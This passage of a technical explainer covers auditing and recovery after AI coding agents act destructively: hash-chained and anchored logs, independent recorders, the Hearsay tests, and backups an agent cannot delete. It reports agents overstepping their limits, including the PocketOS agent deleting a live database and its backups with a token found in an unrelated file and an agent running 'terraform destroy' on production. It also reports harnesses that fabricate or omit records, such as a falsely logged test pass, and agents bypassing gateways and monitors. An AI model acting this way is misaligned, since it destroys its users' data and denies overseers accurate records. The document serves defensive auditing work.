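More frequent anchors shrink this gap, but only if they leave the machine. CATP prepares an anchor of about 191 bytes but doesn't send it, so whoever installs CATP has to supply the program that publishes it. A network failure would widen the gap. Anchoring after a set number of entries also works poorly for small jobs. The run in the invented case has three entries, so a system that anchored every 100 entries might leave the whole run uncovered for hours. It would be sensible to also anchor at fixed times and at the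 end of each run.

If the company anchors its log every hour, the 15:00 anchor covers all three entries. At 15:30 the staff recompute the chain, and it matches the anchor. They know that nobody has changed or removed the entries for 14:07 and 14:09 since 15:00. They cannot rule out a change in the 51 minutes between the last entry and the anchor, because the outside party held no anchor for these entries until then. An anchor at the end of the run would have reduced this gap to about a minute.

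### What each layer detects and costs

Agent Flight Recorder combines all of these parts. It chains the events, builds a Merkle tree over each batch of 100, and links the root of each batch to the one before, so that a missing batch leaves a gap. It then publishes the linked root on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain together. Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions, including the last two, and added one layer at a time:

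| Tampering | Plain log | With hash chain | With Merkle tree | With anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering events | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keeping a divergent copy | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain alone missed edits and deletions only when they affected the final event. This design stores each event's fingerprint only in the next event, and no event follows the final one. The Merkle tree detected these changes because the software had already stored the final event's fingerprint when it sealed the batch.

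The simulated forger evidently did not recompute the chain after each change, since a recomputed chain would have passed. The 90% and 100% figures therefore apply to a fairly careless forger. Only the anchor helps against someone who rewrites all the stored fingerprints. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that detecting the removal of entries from the end of the log after a break-in requires a copy of the log on another machine.

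The complete system used a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. The paper describes all of this as overhead, but its measurements put plain logging at 20 microseconds and 272 bytes, so the system added about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. Roughly one event in a hundred took about 30 milliseconds, because the software had to seal a batch and sign the blockchain transaction. These figures come from artificial workloads, but a replay of 38 real events from a coding agent showed a similar pattern.

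CATP adds a median of about 85 milliseconds to each action, roughly 1,800 times as long as Flight Recorder takes. In that time, CATP also loads and applies the policy and forces its records onto the disk before the action can proceed. Zhou did not time these steps separately, but hashing probably accounts for very little of the total. The delay is still short compared with the seconds a language model often takes to choose its next action.

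Anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $6,885 on the Ethereum blockchain, or $2.30 on a rollup, a cheaper network that settles its transactions on Ethereum. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computing work on a test network and multiplied it by assumed prices, so actual costs will vary. On the rollup, batches of ten would cost $22.95 and, at one event per second, leave at most about ten seconds of events without an anchor. Batches of 1,000 would cost 23 cents and leave at most about 17 minutes of events without one.

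The checking software can also have faults. CATP can issue a signed receipt that repeats some of a log entry's contents. Zhou made validly signed receipts that contradicted the log, for example about whether CATP had allowed the action. The checking software accepted five kinds of contradiction because it never compared the contradictory fields with the entry. It rejected all five once it made those comparisons.

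### Choosing between a blockchain, a timestamp service and write-once storage

An anchor can go anywhere a forger would find hard to alter. Bayer and colleagues suggested newspaper advertisements, since libraries in many places keep the papers on microfilm. A timestamp service is more convenient. It adds the current time to a fingerprint, signs the two together and returns the result. *NovaFabric* (2026) does this for complete records of agent runs.

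The service might collude with a customer to backdate a fingerprint. To guard against this, Haber and Stornetta proposed chaining the service's certificates, so that a false one would have to fit between certificates other customers already held. The only remaining fraud they saw was a chain of fake certificates so long that even the most suspicious challenger would give up checking it.

Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that a public blockchain's one advantage over the alternatives is that two organisations in a dispute need not have agreed beforehand on whom to trust. This is true of the anchor itself, but the checker still has to know which blockchain account belongs to the company, and the company still has to hand over the log entries. Many rollups also depend on a single operator, whose outages delay the anchors. The researchers recommend a blockchain only where the parties have no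 agreed intermediary, and they did not test it against a timestamp service.

A more serious weakness for recovery is that nobody can reconstruct a missing entry from a fingerprint, whichever anchor is used. If the 14:07 entry disappeared, the anchor would show the staff that the log had been altered, but they would need a surviving copy of the entry to learn that it recorded the deletion of 300 customers.

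Schneier and Kelsey observed that cryptography can only detect the deletion of log entries, and that preventing it takes a write-once medium such as a recordable CD or a paper printout. They mention that Cliff Stoll once attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. Crosby and Wallach's tree suits such media because its finished parts never change, so the software can write them out in order. Many commercial products, however, enforce the write-once rule in software on ordinary disks, and an insider with full privileges and physical access may be able to bypass it. Write-once storage also can't stop an intruder from adding false entries.

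The company in the invented case would probably do best to copy each entry to write-once storage as the harness writes it, and to have a timestamp service sign the latest fingerprint every hour and at the end of each run. The copy preserves the entries, and the timestamp guards against an insider who replaces the whole store. Bindschaedler and colleagues also consider a hash chain with write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. A blockchain anchor would be worthwhile if the company expected a dispute with another organisation over what the agent had done. These methods protect only the entries that reach the log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) shows that if the harness never records an action, every signature, chain and anchor remains valid.

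## Records written by a second party

A chained and anchored log has integrity, which means its entries are still as the harness wrote them. It may still be incomplete, because sealing a log does not ensure that it contains everything that happened.

Suppose that in the invented case the harness never logged the deletion at 14:07. Its log then has two entries and a final fingerprint of 265 under the toy function. At 15:00 the company lodges "two entries, 265" with an outside party. At 15:30 every check passes, because the log never had a different ending.

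In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made aider, a harness for coding agents, keep inaccurate records. In 14 runs, aider left the model's first reply out of the record. In another 14, it added a statement the model never wrote, saying that all the tests had passed. The record's hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

### Why a self-written log cannot prove that nothing else happened

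*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proves that no method of checking can remove this weakness. Suppose a checker has only the harness's log, with its entries for 14:05 and 14:09, and has to check the claim that the agent changed no customer records except by merging the 40 duplicates. The log could be the same whether the agent only merged the duplicates and sent the emails or also deleted 300 customers without the harness recording it. The claim is true in the first case and false in the second, but any rule the checker applies gives the same verdict in both because its input is the same. A rule that never gives a wrong verdict can therefore only answer "undecidable".

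The general proof works the same way. A world is a possible history, including the records it leaves. A rule is sound if it supports a claim only when the claim is true and contradicts it only when the claim is false. In world w, the rule reads the records r(w). If r(w₁) = r(w₂), the rule gives the same verdict for both worlds. If the claim is also true in w₁ and false in w₂, a sound rule must therefore return "undecidable".

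If an agent could always have taken a forbidden action that neither the harness nor any independent record captured, no sound rule can support the claim that it took none. The records would be the same either way. Signatures, chains and anchors don't help, because they protect existing entries and an unrecorded action has no entry to protect.

The proof assumes a simple model in which the audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own records. It may leave actions out, but it never records one it did not take. An independent writer accurately records whatever passes through it, and the audited party cannot alter or forge those records. The model also assumes that when an independent writer logs an approval from a signed-in account, the account's holder gave that approval.

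The aider runs show that a harness can also invent entries, contrary to the model. This does not make the log more trustworthy, since allowing for inventions only increases the number of histories that could have produced it. The assumption that independent writers are accurate is more doubtful, because some real recorders lose most of what passes through them.

Disproving a claim is much easier than supporting it. One authenticated entry in the database's log showing that the agent's account deleted customers is enough to contradict the claim about the merges. If the policy instead allows any action that has a permit, the checker also needs a complete log of permits to show that none covered the deletion. Supporting a claim requires independent records that would have shown any forbidden action, and even these aren't enough if the agent can bypass the recorder.

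This result is about proof, so a company with a well-tested harness can still reasonably treat its log as evidence that nothing else happened. That evidence is weakest after an unexplained loss, when staff have reason to suspect the harness itself.

### Four places for an independent recorder

Some designs separate the log from the model but not from the harness. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the harness signs a receipt for every tool call with a key the model does not have. This prevents the model from passing off an invented call as a real one, but the harness is still the only writer of the log. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) points out that a recorder inside the agent's process shares the agent's memory and environment variables, where software often keeps its keys.

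A recorder outside the harness can sit in four places. For the deletion at 14:07, each would capture something different:

| Recorder | What it would hold | How the deletion could escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The model's request to delete, and the reply the harness passed back | A script deletes the rows without a request from the model |
| Tool gateway | The exact call, and whether the gateway allowed it | The agent reaches the database through its shell |
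| Operating system kernel | A program on the agent's machine connecting to the database | The recorder drops events, or the program runs later |
| Database | The deletion of 300 rows, and the account responsible | The company has not switched on logging of row changes |

### The model provider and the tool gateway

The model provider receives every tool call the model requests and nearly every result, and the harness cannot edit the provider's copy afterwards. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of 708 model calls from three harnesses, and every copy matched the researchers' own recording byte for byte. For two other harnesses, which streamed their requests, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls.

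Amazon Bedrock, a service for running models, can log full requests and responses, but the feature is off by default, according to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*. It delivers the logs only to storage in the customer's own account, so the customer has to make sure the agent's credentials can't access that storage.

Like the run record, the provider's copy contains only requests and replies, which may not match the actions' effects. The harness can also pass on a false result. Dai and colleagues set up a harness that, in 11 runs, changed a failed test to a pass before the result reached the model or the run record. The log of model traffic contained the false pass, but a separate log of the programs that ran contained the test's real exit code, a number that signals success or failure. Checking the exit codes exposed all 11 false results and raised no alarm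 on 14 ordinary runs.

A gateway sits between the agent and its tools and receives each call before it runs. By default, the gateway that Kodathala describes only allows or refuses a call and leaves something else to run it, so its log shows what the agent was allowed to do but not what happened. The proxy in *Epistemic Guard* passes the call on and records one of four outcomes: the tool succeeded, the tool reported an error, the call was rejected before it ran, or the tool crashed partway through. It marks a crashed call as executed, which is the right choice for recovery because the change may have gone through before the crash.

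Agents can easily go around a gateway. Kodathala tested one with two agent runtimes whose built-in shell, file and web tools were still on, and the model used those tools for the sensitive action without going through the gateway. Kodathala proposes disabling the overlapping tools and checking that they stay off, blocking other routes to the network, and keeping the passwords for outside services on the gateway. Keeping the passwords there is probably the most robust of these remedies, because the agent can then do little with a route that the company overlooked. In the invented case, a shell command could not delete customers if only the gateway could log in to the database.

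### The operating system kernel

A program has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or use the network. A recorder in the kernel can therefore capture each file a script opens and each program it starts, while a run record may contain only the command that started the script. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a recorder, built with eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel. The recorder follows the agent's process and all its descendants. It also reads the agent's model traffic before encryption, so that it can link each action to the reply that prompted it. In three tasks with Claude Code, it slowed the work by an average of 2.9%.

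An agent can also cause actions outside its own family of processes. It might write a script and have the system's scheduler, which the agent did not start, run it an hour later. AgentSight would not connect the script with the agent, partly because it looks for actions within half a second of a model's reply. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, solved this by labelling every file and network connection the agent writes to. A program that later opens a labelled file inherits the label, which leads back to the original exchange with the model. This worked in both of their case studies and slowed three tasks by 4.5% to 8%. They have not measured how often labels spread to unrelated programs or fail to spread when they should.

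A kernel recorder can also be incomplete. In *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance*, Houssel, Levillain and colleagues (2026) tested five open-source systems under heavy workloads, such as starting a program 50,000 times. The four that build a graph of how files and programs relate lost 90% to 100% of events in most workloads. The fifth, eAudit, writes a plain stream of events and lost none. *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation* (2023) explained a similar weakness in Linux Audit, a widely used recorder. Linux Audit processes events in a single thread, and when that thread falls behind, it stops receiving events or drops them. A busy but harmless program could therefore cause the recorder to lose the one entry that matters. Anyone relying on such a recorder should at least have it count the events it drops.

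The captured details can be wrong too. Houssel and colleagues found that 282 of Linux's 407 system calls (requests that programs make to the kernel) refer to data in the program's own memory. A program can change that data after the recorder reads it and before the kernel uses it, so the log might name the wrong file. Recording after the kernel has made its own copy largely prevents this. Recorders also need to note whether the kernel allowed each request, or the log will include actions that never happened.

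If the database holding the 300 customers' records ran on another machine, even a perfect kernel recorder on the agent's machine would show a connection to the database at 14:07 but not which rows changed.

### The service acted on

The database and the mail service carry out the changes themselves, so their logs can include an action whichever route the agent took, if they are set to record it. CloudTrail, which records activity in AWS accounts, logs management events by default but not data events, according to AWS's *Understanding CloudTrail events*. Data events include deleting a stored file or an item in DynamoDB, an AWS database, as AWS's *What are the differences between data events and management events in CloudTrail?* explains. A company that kept its customer records in DynamoDB and used the default settings would have no record of the deletion in CloudTrail.

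The second party's log also has to identify the agent. In a worked example in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, a mail gateway shows four emails from the agent's account, while the agent's signed log contains three. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its usual path, its log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account, so the verdict on that email is undecidable. Giving the agent its own account at every service would rule out the last possibility.

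A service's log is usually controlled by the service or its customer's administrators, which is a problem for outsiders who need to rely on it. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that services issue signed receipts. After handling a call, the service records the type of action, the result, the time, and fingerprints of the input and output. It encrypts this record so that only the agent's owner can read it, signs it with its own key, and adds it to a public tamper-evident log. Neither the agent nor the company that runs it can forge a receipt, because neither holds the service's key. Each receipt takes about 0.45 milliseconds of computing time to create and occupies 467 bytes.

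Valid receipts still do not prove that the record is complete. An agent that avoids participating services leaves no receipts, so it looks the same as an idle agent. A service could also collude with the company running the agent. And if the public log holds twenty matching receipts, its operator could return only ten, and those ten would pass every check. Owners can guard against this by downloading the whole log or by having services publish to several independent logs. In May 2026, however, Figuera reported zero adoption and noted that services had no incentive to take part. For now, most companies will have to rely on the ordinary logs of their databases and mail services.

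### Comparing the two records

An independent record becomes useful when someone compares it with the run record in both directions. Checking only whether each logged action really happened would miss the deletion, because the run record has no entry for it. The procedure is:

1. Write the matching rules before reading either record, including a list of the entries that only one of them should contain.
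2. Check that both records cover the same run and period, and verify any hash chains.
3. Split each record into units, such as one tool call or one message, and convert them to a common form.
4. For each unit in the independent record, look for an unused match in the run record. If there is none, report an omission.
5. For each unit in the run record, look for an unused match in the independent record. If there is none, report a fabrication.

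If R is the run record and L is the independent record, the omissions are L \ R and the fabrications are R \ L. A changed entry normally produces one finding of each kind, because the original entry is missing from R and the changed one is missing from L. Each entry in L can match only one entry in R, so a harness cannot log one genuine action twice and have both entries accepted.

At 15:30 the staff in the invented case take the database's log and the mail service's log and select the entries made by the agent's accounts. This excludes the 180 orders, which other users placed. They then compare what remains with the run record:

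| Time | Run record | Database and mail logs | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:05 | Merge 40 customers | Merge 40 customers | Match |
| 14:07 | – | Delete 300 customers | Omission |
| 14:09 | Email 25 customers | Email 25 customers | Match |

If the run record had also listed a backup at 14:06 that the database never made, the comparison would have flagged it as a fabrication. The staff have to check each entry against a log that should contain it. For example, the emails are missing from the database's log only because the database does not send email.

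Real logs are harder to match. The database might record a merge as an update to one row and the deletion of another, so the 40 merges would appear as 80 changes. Matching is far more reliable if the harness gives each call an identifier that the database and mail service also log.

A call may be missing from the harness's log because the harness failed to record it, or because the agent used a route that the harness does not record. The staff can begin the repair before they know the cause, but they should not let the agent run again until they know it.

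### The Hearsay tests

Dai and colleagues measured how well such a comparison works and whether a careful reader could manage without it. They ran five coding harnesses twice on each of fourteen tasks, none longer than seven minutes, for 140 runs. They then removed, changed or added content in copies of 115 of the records, and gave the altered and clean copies to three language models and a human panel.

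The models were good at working out what had gone wrong in a run, and the best of them named the fault in 91% of cases. They were much worse at noticing that the record was false, and the best model noticed only about half of the alterations. The human panel noticed 42 of the 115 and wrongly flagged 11 clean records. The models also overstated how much of their evidence had been supplied or confirmed by someone other than the agent, by 18 to 55 percentage points.

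The independent record in these tests came from a separate process that logged the traffic between harness and model, the programs that ran and the files that changed. Short scripts compared it with the run record in both directions:

| Test | Alterations reported | Clean records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Records that aider falsified while writing them | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Held-out records from a second model's runs | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
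| Three harnesses with a third model, rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| The other two harnesses, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The 84 runs with the third model are the most convincing test, because Dai and colleagues had committed every rule before the records existed. For the held-out records, they wrote some exceptions after seeing the results. With only the exceptions they had named in advance, the comparison would have flagged 37 of the 115 clean records. Most of the 37 were harmless cases in which a run ended before the harness sent its last tool output back to the model. A company that adopts the method should expect similar false alarms while it learns what its own harness normally leaves out.

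A check that never raises a false alarm might be too lax. To rule this out, the researchers compared each of 199 clean records with the independent record of a different task, and the same rules flagged all 199.

The tests also uncovered a real fault. SWE-agent, one of the five harnesses, had left 37 of the third model's 412 tool calls out of its saved records, affecting 19 of 28 runs. Nobody had tampered with these records. In 21 cases the model had requested several calls at once, which SWE-agent does not accept, and in 14 it had supplied an argument that SWE-agent rejects. SWE-agent reported each rejection to the model but saved neither the call nor the rejection. Since it refused these 35 calls, they presumably changed nothing. The other two omissions are unexplained. The gap is still serious for an investigator, because a record that silently omits refused calls gives a false picture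 of what the agent tried to do.

In a further test, a language model received the matching rules and the independent record and tried to add one undetected falsehood to each of 100 records. All 65 attempts that used new text failed. The other 35 reused genuine text from the run and passed, because the original rules let a match count more than once. After a stricter version of the rules was repaired, the model failed in all 50 attempts of a second round, but the stricter rules also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness.

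These results come from short coding tasks in a sandbox, and the researchers made the alterations themselves. The method assumes that the harness cannot write to the independent record or reach the model by another route. Dai and colleagues enforced this on the 84 runs by confining the harness to a network whose only exit was through the recorder. A company that controls the recorder could still rewrite the independent record, and only the provider's copy would then expose the change. The comparison also can't check a run's last tool output, which never goes back to the model, and one of the two missed alterations was to such an output.

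A bigger limitation in the invented case is that the scripts compare messages and tool calls, not database changes. They would report the deletion if the model had requested it and the harness had failed to log the request. But if a faulty harness had deleted the customers without a request from the model, the scripts would have had nothing to compare, and the staff would need the database's own log. Few companies have even the simpler kind of second record, since only the harness wrote records in all sixteen frameworks that Dai and colleagues audited.

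The database's log also has to contain enough detail. *Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes between an action that a log covers and one that a reader can reconstruct from it, since many logs record that a call took place but omit its arguments and results. A count of deleted rows would be enough to expose the agent's omission, but to restore the 300 customer records, the staff would still need a backup that the agent could not delete.

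## Snapshots the agent cannot delete

An agent that can delete 300 customer records can often also delete the backup that would restore them. In two incidents in early 2026, agents deleted backups by mistake.

### How a copy-on-write snapshot works

Copying a whole database takes time and space, so few companies do it every hour. A copy-on-write snapshot gives nearly the same result without copying any data at first. Storage software divides a disk into small blocks and keeps a map of where each one is. To take a snapshot, it saves a copy of the map and marks every block in the map as in use. This can take only seconds, even for a very large disk.

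When a program changes a block after a snapshot is taken, the software writes the new contents to free space, points the live map at them, and leaves the old block alone. (Some systems instead copy the old contents elsewhere and then overwrite the block, hence the name "copy-on-write".) Either way, reading the disk through the snapshot's map still returns the old contents. Once no snapshot uses an old block, the software reuses the space.

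The space snapshots take up therefore depends on how much data changes. Suppose the database in the invented case takes up 100 GB and users change 0.5 GB of it each hour. A day of full hourly copies would fill 2,400 GB, but 24 hourly snapshots would add only about 12 GB to the live database. Customers of Railway, a cloud host, pay only for data that isn't already in another snapshot or the live volume (a virtual disk), according to Railway's *Backups*. The saving disappears if an agent rewrites the whole database, because the snapshot then has to hold 100 GB of old blocks. Some systems discard old snapshots when the disk fills up, so an agent could destroy them by writing enough data to fill it.

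Sharing blocks also makes snapshots fragile. The live database and the snapshot use the same copy of every block that has not changed since the snapshot was taken, so if the disk fails, both are lost. A snapshot on the same disk can quickly undo a bad edit, but recovering from a disk failure requires a copy somewhere else.

### What makes a backup independent

A backup is independent of an agent if the agent cannot damage it with anything it can reach. That takes four conditions:

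| Condition | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Separate credentials | The agent finds a key to the backups in a file and uses it |
| Separate storage | Deleting the live volume deletes the backups too |
| Separate deletion rights | The account that writes new backups also erases old ones |
| A schedule the agent does not set | The agent turns backups off, or takes so many that the software discards the old ones |

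Every credential the agent could find matters, and there may be many more of these than its owner meant to give it. An agent with a shell can usually read any file that its user account can read.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor deleted the company's live database, which Railway hosted. PocketOS's founder, Railway and the agent each gave an account of what happened.

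The founder, Jer Crane, wrote that the agent had been working in staging, a test version of the software, when it ran into a credential problem. According to Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given*, the agent decided on its own to fix the problem by deleting a volume, using a Railway access token it had found in an unrelated file. A single request deleted the database and all the backups kept with it in nine seconds. In posts quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026), Crane blamed Railway more than the agent, because Railway had asked for no confirmation and had stored the backups on the same volume as the data. The newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old, and its customers had to reconstruct recent bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Crane complained that more than 30 hours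 later, Railway still had not given a definite answer about recovery.

Railway agrees about the request but not about the backups. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the deletion made the backups "look unavailable" to the customer. Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, even for customers who have not set up backups. Abdelwahab adds that Railway offered tokens with narrower access, but concedes that its interface made tokens with full account access the easiest to create. A Railway employee told Chandler (2026, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*) that much of the delay arose because a support engineer thought someone was already handling the ticket. According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), Crane announced on 27 April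 that Railway had recovered the data.

When Crane asked, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only" and had not checked whether the live system used the same volume. Futurism warned that Crane's account relies heavily on the agent's own explanation. Railway's account independently confirms the request and the token. Nothing confirms that the agent guessed, but a recovery plan doesn't depend on whether it did.

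Published accounts disagree about how much data PocketOS lost. The article in the AI Incident Database entry *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) was written before Railway recovered the data, and it predicts weeks of manual reconstruction. Chandler, writing a week after the recovery, still says the database was restored from the three-month-old copy. Most likely, PocketOS restarted from the old copy and received the rest when Railway found it. Abdelwahab does not identify the copy Railway used, so it is unclear whether the data came from the disaster backups or from the deleted volume, still intact.

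PocketOS's regular backups met none of the first three conditions. The same token gave access to the data and the backups, both were stored on one volume, and the token had permission to delete them. The three-month-old copy survived, but it was too old to be much use to a business that takes bookings every day.

### Copies the customer did not know about

Alexey Grigorev, who founded the online course community DataTalks.Club, had a similar experience two months earlier. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, he describes asking Claude Code to remove some duplicate cloud resources. The agent used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes infrastructure according to a file listing what exists. The agent had unpacked an old version of that file, which listed the live course platform. When it ran `terraform destroy`, it deleted the platform, the database and all the automated snapshots.

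Grigorev paid for faster support from Amazon, whose staff found a snapshot that did not appear in the customer's console. They restored it 24 hours after the deletion, recovering 1,943,200 rows in one table alone. Grigorev had ignored the agent's advice to keep the new project's infrastructure separate.

PocketOS and DataTalks.Club both recovered because their provider held a copy they could not see. An agent can't delete such a copy, but customers can't rely on there being one. Ten days before the PocketOS deletion, Railway's automated support told the customer in mihaelgirotto01-ai's *Volume accidentally overwritten* (2026) that Railway had no snapshots beyond those customers configured themselves. In May, after Abdelwahab had described the disaster backups, another customer, in muckenhammer-create's *Production Data Loss* (2026), asked for any copy that predated an accident. Support replied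 that if the customer had wiped the volume, there was "no path forward".

### A professor's files and a television series

In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber the pages in some old lecture notes. Claude deleted the current syllabus and a year of constitutional law notes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*. Baude recovered the files from Dropbox, which stores copies of a user's files online and keeps earlier versions of them.

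Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, attributes the recovery to the version history being outside Claude's reach. It is hard to tell how well protected the history was, because the model and the way it accessed the files are not public. Claude could evidently delete files in a folder that Dropbox copied, but the older versions were on Dropbox's servers, and deleting them would have taken a separate step. An agent logged in to Baude's Dropbox account might have been able to delete those versions too.

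A version history stored in the same folder as the project is much weaker protection, because a command that deletes the project deletes the history too. Git, a program that records versions of files, normally keeps its history in a hidden folder inside the project. Cross also relates a developer's account, which nobody has independently verified, of a Claude Code agent that deleted about 48,000 project files in 103 seconds in September 2026, along with the local Git history.

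In October 2026, the Swedish broadcaster TV4 lost the finished second season of *The Challenge Sverige* weeks before its premiere, and its programme director said that a backup had failed. The newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that the production company had let an AI agent into the server and that the agent had deleted the edit. TV4 investigated and blamed human error, with no AI involved, according to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026). The recovery is the same whoever deleted the files. The raw footage survived, so editors could cut the season again, but the launch slipped into 2027. *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (Euronews, 2026) puts the loss at hundreds of days of work.

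### Keeping a copy out of reach

Delayed deletion is the simplest protection, but it helps only if it covers every way of deleting a volume. The service hides a deleted volume and erases it only after a set period, during which the owner can get it back. Railway already had a 48-hour delay for volumes deleted through its dashboard, but the agent's request went through an older route that skipped it. Railway has since extended the delay to that route.

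The delay also has to outlast the time people take to notice the deletion. If an agent deletes a volume at 18:00 on a Friday, a 48-hour delay ends at 18:00 on Sunday, before most offices reopen. Railway also treats wiping a volume, which empties it but keeps it in place, as separate from deleting it. Its documentation still warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. In *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*, the customer tlonny, who often wiped test volumes, worried about accidentally wiping the live one. Another user replied that there seemed to be no way to protect the backups.

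Write-once storage, which also suits logs, is stricter. The service doesn't let anyone, even an administrator, change or delete a backup before a set date, so a stolen password can't be used to destroy old backups. But the company pays for the space until then, and it can't delete a copy early if a customer asks it to erase their personal data.

The service also needs a reliable clock, because an intruder who moved the clock far enough forward could make every retention period appear to have ended. *TEE-aided Write Protection Against Privileged Data Tampering* (2019) describes Inuksuk, a system that keeps protected copies of files on an ordinary computer. Each update adds a new version, and deleting a file requires action by the user. Inuksuk does not rely on the operating system's file times, because malicious software with full control of the computer can change the clock.

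A second account, preferably with a different provider, protects against a stolen token and against trouble at the host. In October 2026 an intruder broke into Railway and decrypted stored settings from as many as 1.85% of its customers' workspaces, or about 100,000, according to Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026), in *Incident Report*. Customers often keep passwords and keys in such settings, and Railway's PostgreSQL guide, *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, tells users to put the keys to their offsite backups there.

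That guide recommends exporting the database daily to separate storage, because only such an export survives when a volume or project is deleted. The advice is sound, but the guide's example weakens it. The example puts the storage in the customer's own Railway project, where a token like the one in the PocketOS case could presumably reach it. It also suggests adding a clean-up step to the backup script, so the script's key would need permission to delete. It would be safer to use storage outside Railway, give the script a key that can only add files, and have the storage service remove old backups on its own schedule.

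No credential gives access to an offline copy, such as a disk in a cupboard. Somebody has to connect the disk to update it, though, so offline copies are often old. The guide also mentions keeping an export on a laptop, but developers commonly run coding agents on their laptops. The PocketOS agent found its token on the user's machine.

In the invented case, hourly snapshots stored next to the database would let the company recover quickly from ordinary mistakes. If the volume were lost, the company could restore from a nightly export to a second account with write-once retention, but it could lose up to a day's work.

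### Storage that keeps old versions whatever the computer orders

All these protections depend on someone setting up the right accounts and permissions. Strunk, Goodson and colleagues (2000), in *Design and Implementation of a Self-Securing Storage Device*, built the protection into the storage itself. They assumed an intruder had taken over a computer's operating system and could issue any command its owner could. An ordinary disk would overwrite a file on command, but their device, S4, stores the new version, keeps the old one for a set period, and logs the request.

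An administrator sets this period, the detection window, in advance, and the computer's commands cannot shorten it. If someone discovers the intrusion within the window, the administrator can restore every file as it was just before the intrusion began. The survey *Securing Data in Storage* points out that restoring them may lose legitimate changes made afterwards. The device's log is also an independent record, which *Intrusion Detection, Diagnosis, and Recovery with Self-Securing Storage* (Strunk, Goodson and colleagues, 2002) proposed using to detect intrusions.

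The design suits agents because it protects old versions regardless of why a command is harmful. A confused agent with full control of its machine could not destroy them, and neither could an intruder. Strunk and colleagues measured performance comparable to conventional storage, and estimated that disks of the time could reasonably keep every version for several weeks, especially with compression.

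A device that keeps everything eventually fills up. *A Policy-based Versioning SSD with Intel SGX* (2021) examines later drives that shorten the retention period when they need room. One of them, Project Almanac, kept old versions for 3 to 56 days. In the data that the paper cites, more than half of the attacks went unnoticed for 60 days or longer, by which time the drive would have discarded the clean versions. An agent's mistakes probably come to light sooner, because malicious software is designed to stay hidden, but an error in rarely opened records could also last for months.

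### Why restores need testing

TV4 did not learn that its backup had failed until it needed it. Something similar happened in 2017 to GitLab, which hosts software projects. An engineer trying to repair a secondary copy of the database cleared a data directory, and GitLab lost its live database. *A Backup You Haven't Restored Is Just a Hypothesis* (Tokar, 2026) recounts that the company then found several of its backup systems unusable. GitLab recovered using a snapshot that happened to exist in its staging system, but the snapshot was six hours old.

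Backups can fail without anyone noticing. A scheduled job may have stopped weeks ago, written empty files, or encrypted the backups with a key that nobody kept. The only way to be sure a backup works is to restore it and check the result. Railway's guide suggests loading an export into a scratch database, comparing each table's row count with the count in the live database, and checking a few recent rows by hand. Whoever runs the test should write down how long the restore took and how old the export was, because those are the company's real recovery time and recovery point.

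The guide puts the scratch database on the same server as the live one, so its test shows that the file is good, but not that the company could rebuild its service if the server were gone. Grigorev's test is more thorough. Each night, an automatic process takes 20 to 30 minutes to create a new database from the latest backup, then runs a query on it. The process then stops the new database but keeps it until the next day as a spare. The query only counts the rows in one table, so it would not detect wrong data in the others.

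People or a scheduled program should run these tests, since an agent's message that last night's backup succeeded is only another report.

### How often to copy and how long to keep it

The company can lose, at most, one snapshot interval of the work done before the damage. If it takes a snapshot every hour and damage occurs just before the next one, the newest clean snapshot is almost an hour old. More frequent snapshots reduce this loss, but they do not save work done between the damage and its discovery.

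How long to keep each snapshot depends on people. Let D be the time from the damage to its discovery, and T the time the staff then need to find the right snapshot and start the restore. A snapshot taken just before the damage will still exist if the retention period R is longer than D + T. In the worst case, the last clean snapshot was already one interval, I, old when the damage occurred, so a safe rule is:

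R > I + D + T

Railway keeps daily backups for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 and monthly ones for 89. Rearranging the rule as D + T < R − I gives the longest delay that each schedule is sure to cover:

| Schedule | Kept for | Longest safe delay (discovery and response) | Worst loss of earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 6 days | 5 days | 1 day |
| Weekly | 27 days | 20 days | 7 days |
| Monthly | 89 days | 59 days | 30 days |

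A customer who uses all three schedules and notices a mistake after ten days may have to restore a weekly backup and lose up to a week of work from before the mistake. After 59 days, a usable backup may still exist, but only by luck.

In the invented case, suppose the company takes a snapshot every hour on the hour, and that orders arrive at a steady rate:

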